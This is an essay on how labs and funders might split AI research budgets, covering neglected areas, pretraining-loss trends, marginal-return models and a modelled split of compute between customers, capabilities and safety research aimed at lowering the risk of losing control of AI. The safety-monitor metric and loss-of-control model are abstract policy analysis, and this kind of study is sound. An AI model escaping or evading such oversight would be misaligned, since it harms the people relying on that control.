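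Nottingham advises considering the most neglected work within a popular area before leaving it. A commenter objected that one can repeat this argument forever, because nobody does exactly the same thing as anyone else. Every project is therefore neglected if the category is narrow enough.

A practical way to draw the boundary of a research area is by how easily people could switch projects. If a sparse-autoencoder researcher could move to another interpretability method within a month, the two methods share a labour market, and crowding in one will soon spread to the other. If the move would take two years of retraining, it makes sense to count them as separate areas. The boundary might be wider for money, because a funder can move a grant more easily than a researcher can change fields.

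Interpretability also shows why an area's popularity among researchers is a poor guide to its value. It offers well-defined projects with quick feedback and teaches skills that are useful in ordinary machine-learning jobs, so it would attract newcomers even if other safety problems mattered more.

### Critch's forecasts of neglect

In 2020 the AI researcher Andrew Critch scored ten research areas for how neglected they had been in 2015, how neglected they were at the time and how neglected they would be in 2030. Critch called the scores "entirely subjective", but they are useful because they were written down before the boom in AI. These are five of the ten, with 10 meaning most neglected:

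| Research area | 2015 | 2020 | 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Critch expected neglect to fall most in interpretability and multi-agent reinforcement learning, by four points each. The forecast for interpretability already looks good. According to Nottingham, interpretability was the most popular choice in at least one group of newcomers by 2024, six years before the end of the forecast period.

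Preference learning, which trains models on judgements of which answers are better, was already crowded in 2020. It has since become a standard part of building chatbots, so Critch's score of 0 for 2030 seems about right.

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several AI systems to interact. Companies now run many agents side by side, so there is certainly commercial demand for it. But Critch was most interested in systems that train separately, have competing goals and can communicate, because AI systems from different institutions will probably interact under those conditions. A company that coordinates its own agents has less reason to study that case, so the case could stay neglected even as the wider field becomes saturated.

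Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what agents are and how they make decisions. Critch guessed that about half of the world's progress in it came from the small staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and expected little growth elsewhere. MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations team in 2024. The researchers could continue elsewhere, but the area may well have become more neglected since 2020, whereas Critch had forecast that it would become slightly less so.

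Critch's reasoning about robustness is probably more useful than any of the scores. Companies can't sell products that fail in unfamiliar conditions, so they will pay for this research whatever safety funders do. The reasoning also fits preference learning, but it fits interpretability less well because that field grew quickly without clear commercial benefits.

An area's neglect score isn't a reason to start or stop funding it. Critch gave interpretability 8 out of 10 for its helpfulness in preventing an existential catastrophe and agent foundations 3, so an extra researcher could still do more good in interpretability, even though it is more crowded.

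### The pretraining slowdown

In November 2024 Reuters and other news outlets reported that AI labs were getting disappointing results from larger pretraining runs. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI that May, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Many people concluded that pretraining, the method behind every large language model, was nearing its limits.

Two years later OpenAI released the data to check this. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on text they hadn't seen in training. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and it gives a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

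loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which means it typically assigned the right token a probability of 37 percent. GPT-4 reached a loss of about 0.91, or 40 percent. A later model with a loss of about 0.76, or 47 percent, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the research organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to pretraining loss data from OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

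The 2024 reports were partly right, because OpenAI's pretraining had slowed by late that year and the slowdown lasted another year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The main exception was GPT-4.5, which was larger.

The mistake was to treat slow progress as evidence that further work would add little. Loss plotted against date can flatten because each extra chip helps less, or because the lab is adding few chips. Raschka wanted to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of the date. That chart would come much closer to showing the marginal return, but it still isn't public.

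Raschka thinks pretraining never plateaued and was merely boring, while most of the attention went to reinforcement learning. A LessWrong user suggests instead, in *gw's Shortform* (2026), that OpenAI tried to scale up pretraining for two years and failed, then solved the problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once in a model known as Spud, which appeared around March 2026. Greg Brockman had described Spud in similar terms. On this account, several larger runs could then follow quickly because OpenAI had more compute than its earlier runs had been able to use.

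These accounts imply different answers to whether pretraining at OpenAI was saturated in 2024. If gw is right, more chips would have added little until someone fixed the underlying problems, so pretraining was saturated with capital. It was not saturated with labour, because the people who could fix those problems were extremely valuable. If Raschka is right, it may not have been saturated with either.

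Moving resources to reinforcement learning was probably a good decision in both cases. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, in the middle of the supposed stall. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3, which had about the same pretraining loss. Largely because of reinforcement learning, o3 scored 149 on a capability index, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. A lab could be right to move chips from pretraining to a programme that offered more, and still be wrong to think that pretraining was finished.

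There is some doubt about how sharp the turn in 2026 was. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact and that OpenAI admits its test set is small, but Mowshowitz himself thinks an artefact is unlikely. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens, and it isn't clear that the published figures correct for this. If a new system splits the same passage into 270 tokens instead of 300, an equally good model will have a loss of 1.0 per token instead of 0.9. An uncorrected change could have hidden some progress around 2024, but it wouldn't explain the steep fall in 2026.

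Broader measures of capability show no matching break in 2026. METR researchers proposed in December that models differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). This is only a hypothesis so far. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time, and notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Pretraining loss is therefore a good measure of the pretraining programme's progress but a poor one of the whole lab's.

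### Which signs are worth collecting

The most useful records compare output with the resources used to produce it. A pretraining team can plot loss against compute. A safety team could plot the number of planted misbehaviours its monitor catches against the researcher-months and chips spent on the monitor. Many labs must already have these figures, which are far more informative than a chart of progress by date.

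Funders should also record why they rejected each project that narrowly missed funding, and what had become of it a few years later. This takes little effort and helps show whether an area lacks good projects or lacks money or staff. Pay, unspent grants and duplicate discoveries are better treated as reasons to investigate, because each can have several causes other than saturation.

A lab could go further and run an experiment, choosing at random which projects near its cutoff get extra compute. But to reliably detect a rise in the success rate from 10 to 20 percent, it would need about 200 projects in each group. OpenAI ranks about 300 projects at a time, and only some are near the cutoff. With 20 suitable projects in each round and a round every one to two months, the test would take roughly two to three years. It would be faster if the lab measured a continuous outcome, such as the improvement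 in loss, instead of counting successes.

Any evidence of saturation can go out of date when a new method or tool arrives. A 2021 blog post on Chu and Evans's study, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)*, argues that new tools can still spread quickly through large fields when individual researchers or small labs can check that they work. Its examples are CRISPR gene editing and deep learning. The post argues that new theories spread less easily because success in a large field depends more on social dynamics.

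Nobody seems to have counted how often a saturated area recovers in this way. The famous cases are a biased sample, since people remember deep learning and forget the fields that stayed stuck. The study by Bloom and colleagues is some evidence against expecting a lasting recovery, because the number of researchers needed for each doubling of chip density rose over the decades even though they got many new tools.

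AI may make recoveries more common because it is a new tool for almost every field. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. Recovery can be quick even without one. OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly about 15 months after the November 2024 verdict, so a lab that reviewed its saturated areas every two years could have noticed the change most of a year late.

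## If the returns were known, how should the budget be split?

If a research head knew exactly how much value each extra dollar would add in every programme, the best split would be the one where the last dollar adds the same value in every programme that gets money. If the last $1 million adds 3 units of value in one programme and 2 in another, moving $1 million from the second to the first gains about 1 unit. Each move lowers the marginal return in the programme that gains money and raises it in the one that loses money, until moving more gains nothing.

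Some programmes get no money under this rule, because even their first unit of funding would add less than the last unit spent elsewhere. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) describes how Open Philanthropy applied the rule to global health, using the example of a funder who wants to save children's lives. Preventing malaria in sub-Saharan Africa is so cheap that the funder should pay for childhood cancer treatment in the United States only after the better malaria opportunities run out. Oehlsen adds that no existing philanthropy is large enough to reach that point. A small funder of AI research could likewise be right to put everything into one programme, while a large lab would exhaust its best opportunities and have to fund others.

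The rule needs a common unit of value. Open Philanthropy measured health and income gains against the value of an extra dollar to someone earning $50,000 a year. Nobody has an agreed unit for comparing a better coding model with a better way to catch deception, so a research head has to choose weights. If programme 1 gets a budget of x₁ and produces w₁f(x₁), where w₁ is its weight, and programme 2 does the same with x₂ and w₂, the rule is:

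w₁f′(x₁) = w₂f′(x₂) = λ

Here f′ is the marginal return before weighting, and λ is what one more unit of total budget would add. Funders call λ their bar. A project that would add less than λ per unit shouldn't get the money, even if its programme has an excellent record.

### How the shape of returns changes the split

Suppose a core programme with budget x has a weight of 3, and a hedge with budget y has a weight of 1. When the budgets are equal, an extra unit of funding adds three times as much in the core programme as in the hedge.

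With logarithmic returns, every doubling of a budget adds the same return. The marginal returns are 3/x and 1/y, which are equal when x is three times y, so the core programme gets 75 percent. With square-root returns, the marginal returns are 3/(2√x) and 1/(2√y), which are equal when √x is three times √y. That makes x nine times y, so the core programme gets 90 percent. With linear returns, the marginal returns stay at 3 and 1 however the money is split, so the core programme should get everything.

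For returns of the form x to the power a, with a between 0 and 1, the marginal return is w × a × x^(a−1). Setting these equal gives each programme a budget proportional to

w^(1/(1−a))

| Returns | Core programme | Hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 75% | 25% |
| x^0.2 | 80% | 20% |
| x^0.5 (square root) | 90% | 10% |
| x^0.625 | 95% | 5% |
| x^0.8 | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| Linear | 100% | 0% |

The faster returns diminish, the more the lab should spread its money. Doubling a programme's budget halves its marginal return if returns are logarithmic, but lowers it by only 29 percent if they follow a square root. Linear returns are rare in research. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* gives paying people to haul away a pile of rubbish as an example of linear returns. The closest equivalent in a lab is probably running an established test on more models.

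The loss from assuming the wrong returns curve can be smaller than it appears from the table. If returns follow a square root, the 75/25 split produces 2 percent less than the 90/10 split, which is equivalent to losing 4 percent of the budget. If returns are linear, choosing 75/25 is equivalent to losing 17 percent of the budget. If they are logarithmic, choosing 90/10 is equivalent to losing 9 percent.

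So far the programmes' results add up. Sometimes they multiply, as when a lab can release a more capable model only if it can also monitor it. *When causes multiply* shows that budgets should then be proportional to each programme's output elasticity, the percentage by which the overall result improves when the programme's budget rises by 1 percent. If that figure is 0.6 for the core programme and 0.2 for monitoring, the best split is again 75/25. This matches the logarithmic case because taking the logarithm of a product turns it into a sum. Both programmes need some money, because the overall result is zero if either gets none.

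### Programmes that need a minimum size

Comparing marginal returns works well when they fall steadily from the first unit of resources, but many programmes produce nothing until they reach a certain size. A new training method may show its advantage only in a large run, and the team behind it may need several people with different skills. The first chip or hire adds nothing, so a research head who moves resources one unit at a time would never start the programme.

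Go back to square-root returns, with a total budget of 100, and suppose the hedge has to spend 5 units on setting up before it yields anything:

| Hedge's budget | Output of core programme | Output of hedge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 0 | 30.0 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 0 | 29.4 |
| 10 | 28.5 | 2.2 | 30.7 |
| 14.5 | 27.7 | 3.1 | 30.8 |

The set-up cost raises the hedge's best budget from 10 to 14.5. A budget of 4 is worse than none because it takes money from the core programme and buys nothing. If the set-up cost were above 10, the lab should drop the hedge. With square-root returns and one hedge, this cutoff always equals the budget the hedge would get with no set-up cost.

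Spreading the budget too thinly wastes even more when there are several hedges. Say the lab has reserved 20 units for hedges like this one. A single hedge would yield 3.9, two would yield 4.5 between them, three would yield 3.9, and four or more would yield nothing. A research head has to compare whole plans, because the returns on the first units spent don't show what a hedge would yield beyond its set-up cost. OpenAI's ranking of about 300 projects, with fewer than two people per project on average, would worry me if many of the projects had a large minimum size. But plenty of AI ideas get a first test from one person and a few chips.

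### The case for logarithmic returns

The usual argument that research returns are roughly logarithmic comes from a series of essays Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Project. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* begins the argument with a single problem that takes some amount of work, D, to solve, where nobody knows even roughly how large D is. As a guide, the argument applies if no tenfold range, such as 10 to 100 researcher-years, has more than a 30 percent chance of containing D.

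With so little to go on, a reasonable approximation is that D is equally likely to fall within any doubling of the work. If D lies between x and y, the chance of solving the problem by the time researchers have put in z is:

chance of success = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

For a problem that could take anywhere from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, each doubling of effort adds 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. Going from 10 to 20 researcher-years helps as much as going from 50,000 to 100,000. If the problem might be impossible, the chance of success has to be multiplied by the probability that the problem is solvable.

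The approximation fails when researchers know that part of the work is unavoidable. If a problem needs 1,000 units of routine work as well as an unknown amount of insight, the first 999 units cannot solve it, so the minimum-size problem applies here too.

Cotton-Barratt argues that the returns to a whole field, which contains many problems, should also be roughly logarithmic. A field might have ten problems that take one researcher-year each, ten that take 10 and ten that take 100. The three groups would take 10, 100 and 1,000 researcher-years to solve, but if the hard problems are no more valuable on average than the easy ones, each group brings the same benefit.

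Roughly logarithmic returns don't depend much on researchers knowing which problems are easy. Cotton-Barratt simulated 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 percent harder than the one before, with researchers working on all of them at once. When total effort doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 units, the marginal return fell by a factor of 1.4, compared with a factor of 2 for logarithmic returns. With 200 problems, which covered a wider range of difficulty, it fell by a factor of 1.9.

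The theory is weakest at the beginning and end of a field, and in fields where one discovery is worth far more than the rest. The last limitation is a problem for AI, where research heads fund long shots because one of them might prove as valuable as reasoning models did.

The historical evidence suggests logarithmic returns, but it is thin. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries had accumulated at a steady rate while the resources for science grew exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce this pattern. New drug approvals in the United States follow it too, though Cotton-Barratt concedes that the exhaustion of easy discoveries may not be the whole explanation. Other curves could fit such data nearly as well. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* describes a process that makes only limited progress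 however much effort goes in, yet looks much like logarithmic returns over a wide range.

A study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that Cotton-Barratt cites found logarithmic returns in mature fields and square-root returns in new ones. It counted first-rate contributors, which may be a poor measure of progress. If the finding holds for AI, speculative programmes in young areas should get a growing share as budgets rise. Suppose a mature core programme and a young hedge have equal marginal returns today, and a larger budget lets the lab fund both until those returns fall by 10 percent. The core programme should then grow by 11 percent and the hedge by 23 percent. Open Philanthropy used the same reasoning in 2022 to conclude that its support for GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, should change more than proportionally when Open Philanthropy's assets change.

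A funder may also face a different curve from a lab. The forum post *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* shows that if the number of opportunities increases according to a power law as cost-effectiveness falls, total returns take the form x to the power a. It cites Open Philanthropy's estimate for GiveWell's charities, which corresponds to an a of 0.625, or a 95/5 split in the table above. Cotton-Barratt replied that the original model still seemed better for the difficulty of finding breakthroughs, but that the alternative might suit research funding, because there could be a great many opportunities to fund mediocre work.

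For AI research, I would start by assuming returns between logarithmic and square-root, which would give the hedge in the example 10 to 25 percent of the budget. The weights deserve as much attention as the curve, because with square-root returns, lowering the core programme's weight from 3 to 2 doubles the hedge's share from 10 to 20 percent.

### A model of a lab's compute

A lab's compute has to serve customers as well as researchers. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, suggests legal minimums for American companies, such as 70 percent of compute for outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research. That would leave about 5 percent for capabilities research. The group also recommends a trial with a safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent. It offers these shares as tentative examples and doesn't derive them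 from a model.

Gan models an imaginary lab, using several numbers from the AI Futures Project. The lab starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent in serving customers. Its compute doubles every six months. The model begins when AI can fully automate programming and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at nearly everything, which takes 18 months at the starting split.

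Because research speed grows with the square root of compute in this model, halving capability research's share cuts its speed by 29 percent at any given level of capability and total compute, and delays the end of the period by 4.1 months. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces the risk of losing control of AI:

risk per month = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

h is the monthly danger from having a model at the current capability level, and k is the danger from each step to a stronger one. A slower lab spends more months exposed to h but takes the same steps. Adding 0.69 to S halves all later risk. Half of the lab's usual safety learning needs no dedicated compute, for example because staff learn from watching released models. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only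 about a fifth.

A regulator chooses the split that minimises the probability of catastrophe, within two limits. Customers can lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and no level of capability can arrive more than 12 months late, to limit the risk that a rival overtakes the lab.

### Whether customers or capability research should give up compute

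Moving a percentage point of compute from capability research to safety reduces risk 25 percent more than moving a point from customers, because slower progress also gives safety researchers more time. But the delay also leaves customers worse off, by an amount that depends on how many of the chips used for capability research could serve them when the period ends.

Gan's break-even point is a customer share of 63.5 percent after the period ends. If customers could use more than that, taking compute from them now is cheaper, and if they could use less, taking it from capability research is. (The threshold of about 64 percent described earlier is a different one. It concerns research's present share of compute.)

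The two cases in the table show how much this matters. Each figure is the reduction in total risk per unit of service that customers lose, in the model's own units.

| Customers' share after the period | Compute taken from customers | Compute taken from capability research |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 |

Customers also have diminishing returns, so each chip they give up harms them more than the last. Once the regulator lets them lose more than about 30 percent of their services, taking the next chip from capability research does less harm, even if customers could later use every chip that research released. The regulator should then take chips from both, keeping the harm from losing one more chip equal between them.

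### Why safety spending comes early

With a constant split, the 11.5 percent limit allows the regulator to raise safety research from 5 to 14.8 percent of compute, all of it taken from customers. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 percent. Varying the split over time achieves more for the same loss of services:

| Plan | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Starting split throughout | 75.0% |
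| Constant 14.8% for safety | 57.7% |
| 25.8% for safety, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | 51.0% |

The twelve-stage plan starts with more than a third of compute in safety research and returns that share to 5 percent halfway to the final level of capability. Letting the regulator also cut capability research would lower the probability by less than one more percentage point.

Early spending helps because knowledge gained in the first month reduces the risk in every later month, and by the last month almost no time remains for new knowledge to reduce risk. It also takes less away from customers, because the lab has fewer chips and weaker models to serve them with at the start.

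Both reasons would matter less if safety research became much more productive as models improved. In Gan's baseline, better models make capability research ten times as fast but don't speed up safety research. Gan also tested a threefold rise in safety productivity, and early spending was still better. Later spending could be better only if the rise exceeded 3.2-fold, and even that might not be enough. Such a rise seems quite possible if AI systems can do safety research nearly as well as capability research, so I would first question the assumption that better models don't speed up safety research.

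The AI Futures Project puts more value on extra time late in the period, when smarter AIs could help with alignment and moving too fast is most dangerous. It criticises constant compute shares because the extra time they provide comes mostly at fairly low levels of capability. Gan's early safety spending needn't slow capability research at all, so a regulator could in principle combine it with a later slowdown.

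### Committing to a constant share

A regulator may have to set the shares before anyone knows how well safety research works. Gan studied this problem with 13 versions of the model. In some, safety research was only a quarter or half as productive, while in others its findings carried over poorly to stronger AI models or danger continued after the period ended. For each limit on lost services, Gan looked for a single constant split that came as close as possible to the best constant split for every version.

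In the ten versions where safety research did not improve capabilities, the chosen split was never more than 0.28 percentage points worse than the best one. The regulator could work out in advance which splits customers could afford, and roughly the same split was best each time.

But Gan compared constant splits only with other constant splits. In the baseline, a constant share does 6.7 points worse than a twelve-stage schedule, so a fixed pledge can be a good response to ignorance about safety research and still waste compute by using it at the wrong times. A small loss from ignorance also doesn't mean that the risk is small. In one version with continuing danger, the chosen split left a 99 percent probability of catastrophe, and no other constant split could have done much better.

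Not knowing the returns led to a larger loss when safety research also sped up capabilities. In those versions, each chip used for safety advanced capabilities as much as a fifth of a chip used for capability research did, and the chosen split was up to 5.9 points worse than the best one at the 11.5 percent limit. Faster progress brought customers better services sooner, so a regulator who had known about this effect could have put more chips into safety research.

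The AI Futures Project assumes the same rate of leakage for its own proposal. In its example, the 25 percent safety share advances capabilities as much as spending another 5 percent on capabilities research would. Under Gan's formula for research speed, cutting capabilities research from 50 to 5 percent would delay the end of the period by about 15 months without leakage and about 10 months with it. The AI Futures Project thinks China would need a year to catch up if the United States stopped, so only the 10-month delay fits within that time.

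The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the results and most of the code from their safety research, to discourage them from passing off capabilities work as safety research. A company that cheated would be paying for research its competitors could use. But companies might also keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful. The group suggests starting with a minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to be harmless even if companies spent it all on capabilities.

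### Which results rest on assumed numbers

Gan's probabilities describe a scenario and aren't forecasts. The AI Futures Project gave the 75 percent figure "for the sake of example". It also estimated that regulation based on safety cases (evidence that a company's plans are safe) could reduce that figure to about 40 percent. Gan instead used the 40 percent for a 12-month pause at the start, and set the productivity of safety research to match.

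| Assumption | Baseline | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe probability at the starting split | 75% | At 25%, the twelve-stage plan reduces it to 14% |
| Catastrophe probability after a 12-month pause | 40% | At 30%, the twelve-stage plan reaches 43%; at 50%, it reaches 58% |
| Capability research's starting share | 50% | At 65%, capability research is the cheaper source whatever customers can use later |
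| Value of customer services | Square root | With a fourth root, capability research is the cheaper source in both cases above; with a power of 0.75, customers are |

The falls from 75 to 51 percent and from 25 to 14 percent both correspond to a reduction of about 49 percent in cumulative risk, the sum of the monthly risks. That proportion depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured on this scale. The advantage of spending early depends on the assumed shapes of the curves, but not on the 75 percent figure.

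There is some evidence on how quickly the value of extra customer services diminishes. Gan cites estimates that when the price of AI output falls by 1 percent, customers buy only slightly over 1 percent more in the short run. If that also held in the long run, the value of extra services would diminish so quickly that it would be better to take safety compute from capability research than from customers in practically every case. But customers may find many more uses for cheap AI once they have had time to adapt. The value of extra services would then diminish more slowly, which would favour taking the compute from customers.

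## Does uncertainty favour spreading the money or concentrating it?

Research heads have to guess what each programme will return. A well-known argument from economics implies that a donor who is unsure should still give everything to whichever programme looks best, rather than fund several in case the best guess is wrong.

### The argument for a single programme

In *Giving your all* (1997), the economist Steven Landsburg considered a donor who plans to give to both the aid charity CARE and the American Cancer Society. If a stranger gave CARE $100 first, few donors would decide that CARE now had enough and give only to the cancer society. But the donor's own first $100 helps CARE no more than the stranger's did, so if CARE was the best place for the donor's first $100, it is also the best place for the next $100.

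*The one charity theorem* puts the argument in mathematical form. If the gifts x₁, x₂ and so on are small, the good they do is approximately

value ≈ u(0) + x₁u₁ + x₂u₂ + … + xₙuₙ

where u(0) is the value without the gifts and u₁ is the marginal return of charity 1. With a fixed sum to give, this total is highest when all the money goes to the charity with the highest marginal return.

Uncertainty about success makes no difference to a donor who cares only about expected value. Doubt about the probabilities doesn't matter either. If a programme's chance of success could equally well be 5 or 15 percent, the donor should treat it as 10 percent.

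One reply to Landsburg, *On giving to charity*, rejects the assumption that the total given is fixed, since a new appeal can lead people to give more. That matters to a foundation whose range of programmes attracts extra donors, but much less to a lab dividing this quarter's chips. *Philanthropic diversification* points out that new evidence may change a donor's mind about which charity is best, which is a good reason to switch programmes later but not to fund several today.

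For AI budgets, the weakest assumption is that the gifts are small. If returns are logarithmic, adding $1 million to a programme that already has $100 million lowers its marginal return by 1 percent, so the ranking of programmes will rarely change. Adding $5 million to a programme that has $5 million halves its marginal return. In *When should altruists be financially risk averse*, Brian Tomasik therefore advises donors to diversify among small start-ups but not among large charities that can easily expand. Many AI safety organisations are small enough that a single grant could fund all their best opportunities.

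Critical mass is a separate argument for concentration. Tomasik notes that a small organisation needs enough money to take off, but can't grow quickly even if it suddenly receives millions. Once a new team has enough to start, a funder can therefore spend the rest elsewhere.

Each extra programme also takes up staff time. Holden Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016), written when Karnofsky was helping to run Open Philanthropy, reports a huge benefit from having one full-time person on a cause, with informed feedback from one to three others. Adding more people seemed to bring rapidly diminishing returns. One full-time person is a quarter of the staff at a foundation with four employees, but only 1% at a foundation with a hundred.

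### Diminishing returns

Karnofsky also gave the simplest argument for spreading. Imagine ten causes, one of which is five times as good as each of the others. Karnofsky guessed that for causes like AI risk, beyond some tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. If a tenth of the budget does 1 unit of good in an ordinary cause and 5 in the best one, the possible splits compare as follows:

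| Split | Good done |
|---|---|
| Everything to the best cause | 10 |
| A tenth to each cause | 14 |
| 53% to the best cause, about 5% to each of the others | 15.7 |

The last row comes from applying the rule of equal marginal returns to a power curve that fits Karnofsky's guess. The rule spreads the money, but very unevenly. If the best cause were 50 times as good as the others, it would give that cause 97 percent of the money. Karnofsky accepted that diminishing returns don't justify much diversification when one cause is better by orders of magnitude.

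The guess is ten years old. Coefficient Giving expected to direct about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026, so either returns now start to fall steeply at a much higher level of spending, or much of that money is well past the point where they do.

This calculation doesn't depend on uncertainty, because the same split would be best if the funder knew every return exactly. Uncertainty matters when it narrows the gap between causes. Karnofsky imagined that one of the ten causes, nobody knows which, is worth 1,000 units and another is worth nothing. Each cause then has a 10 percent chance of being the 1,000-unit one, which adds 100 to its expected value. The best-looking cause is now worth 104 and the others 100.8 each, so it is hardly better. With diminishing returns, an even split does about 1,011 units of good, compared with 208 from funding only the best-looking cause. With linear returns,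 however, funding only that cause would still do more good, 1,040 units compared with 1,011. Uncertainty and diminishing returns strongly favour spreading only when both are present.

### The optimizer's curse

Ranking projects also exaggerates how good the top one is, because a project comes top partly on merit and partly because somebody overestimated it. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that anyone who takes the estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are right on average.

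*Optimizer's curse* reproduces Smith and Winkler's simplest example, in which three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, which is also the expected disappointment from choosing that option. With 300 options, about the number of projects that OpenAI ranks, the expected disappointment would be about 2.9. It is smaller for real projects because they differ in value. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction replaced faulty figures in the original paper but confirmed that disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart.

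This doesn't by itself justify spreading the money, because the second-ranked project is probably overestimated too. The remedy is to correct the estimates. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that both Smith and Winkler and a similar paper a year later used hierarchical Bayesian analysis. In its simplest form, this method pulls each estimate towards the average for similar projects:

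corrected estimate = m + r × (estimate − m), where r = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here m is the average value of such projects, τ is how widely their true values vary, and σ is the typical error in an estimate. If estimates are very noisy, r is close to zero and the funder should mostly rely on the average.

When every estimate is equally noisy, the correction changes the budget but not the ranking. Suppose a core programme is estimated at 3 and a hedge at 1, with m = 2 and r = 0.5. The corrected values are 2.5 and 1.5. With square-root returns, the best split changes from 90/10 to 74/26.

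When some estimates are noisier than others, the correction usually hurts long shots. Say projects are worth 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 4. A routine project has an estimate of 10 and a typical error of 2, while a long shot has an estimate of 14 and a typical error of 8. The correction lowers the routine project to 9 and the long shot to 6.8, which puts the routine project ahead. In *Hits-Based Giving*, Coefficient Giving similarly concedes that its staff suspect their estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, which can be a reason to choose the safer option even when the riskier one has the higher estimate.

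But a funder can also overdo the correction. The formula assumes that true values follow a bell curve, in which enormous successes almost never happen. If a few projects are worth a thousand times the average, a funder who pulls every estimate strongly towards the average would overlook the most valuable ones.

### Hits-based giving

Open Philanthropy called its approach hits-based giving. A funder using it accepts many failures because a few very large successes can make up for all of them, as in venture capital. Open Philanthropy's examples included the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which helped start the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the research behind the contraceptive pill.

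These cases show that large hits happen, but not how often. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that survivorship bias might have affected its choice of examples. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get*, proposed a study to find out how often such giving succeeds and offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry it out. Coefficient Giving now has its own examples of hits and misses, but these don't establish a hit rate either. It began funding David Baker's work on protein design in 2017, when applying machine learning to the problem was unproven, and Baker shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. Coefficient Giving also admits that its grants for gene drives against malaria haven't yet saved any lives, and that governments never authorised most of the pandemic preparedness money its grantees campaigned for.

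A funder may need many grants to estimate its hit rate. If every grant has an independent 10 percent chance of being a hit, ten grants will produce no hits 35 percent of the time. To have a 99 percent chance of at least one hit, the funder needs 44 grants. Karnofsky counted learning from more grants as a benefit of working in many causes, because a funder with one long shot may never learn whether its judgement is any good. He added that the benefit was limited, since the same reasoning lay behind all of Open Philanthropy's bets.

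Hits-based giving means being indifferent to risk, though it is often taken as advice to make many small bets. If returns were linear, one $10 million grant with a 10 percent chance of success would be as good as ten $1 million grants that each had the same chance and a tenth of the payoff. The case for making ten grants rests on diminishing returns and on what the funder can learn.

### Reasonable people disagree about what matters

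So far the funder has been able to compare programmes on one scale. Karnofsky uses "worldview" to mean a set of beliefs, about both facts and values, that is so hard to settle that reasonable people stay divided. His example compares malaria nets with campaigns to free hens from cages. By Open Philanthropy's rough estimates, someone who values a year of a chicken's life as much as a year of human life should think the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the nets, while someone who thinks chickens don't matter should think the campaigns do no good.

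Karnofsky suggested imagining that people with different values make an agreement before they know who will be rich. They might agree that whoever gets most of the money will support everyone's favourite cause up to the point where returns fall steeply. If ten times the money does twice the good, a rich person who gives a tenth to each of ten causes achieves half as much for their own favourite as they would have with the whole budget, but the other nine causes gain far more. The argument works without a common scale, but only if the funder cares what people would have agreed to.

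Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, a later statement of the policy, relies mainly on the idea that values may have no common scale, and treats diminishing returns as a supporting argument. The foundation says it has no precise formula for the shares and accepts that its approach won't maximise impact by any single standard.

The argument from values is weaker within an AI research budget. Researchers who disagree about whether human feedback will control much stronger models mostly disagree about a factual question, and they can put probabilities on the answers. Values matter more when a funder chooses between, say, preventing discrimination by today's systems and preventing human extinction.

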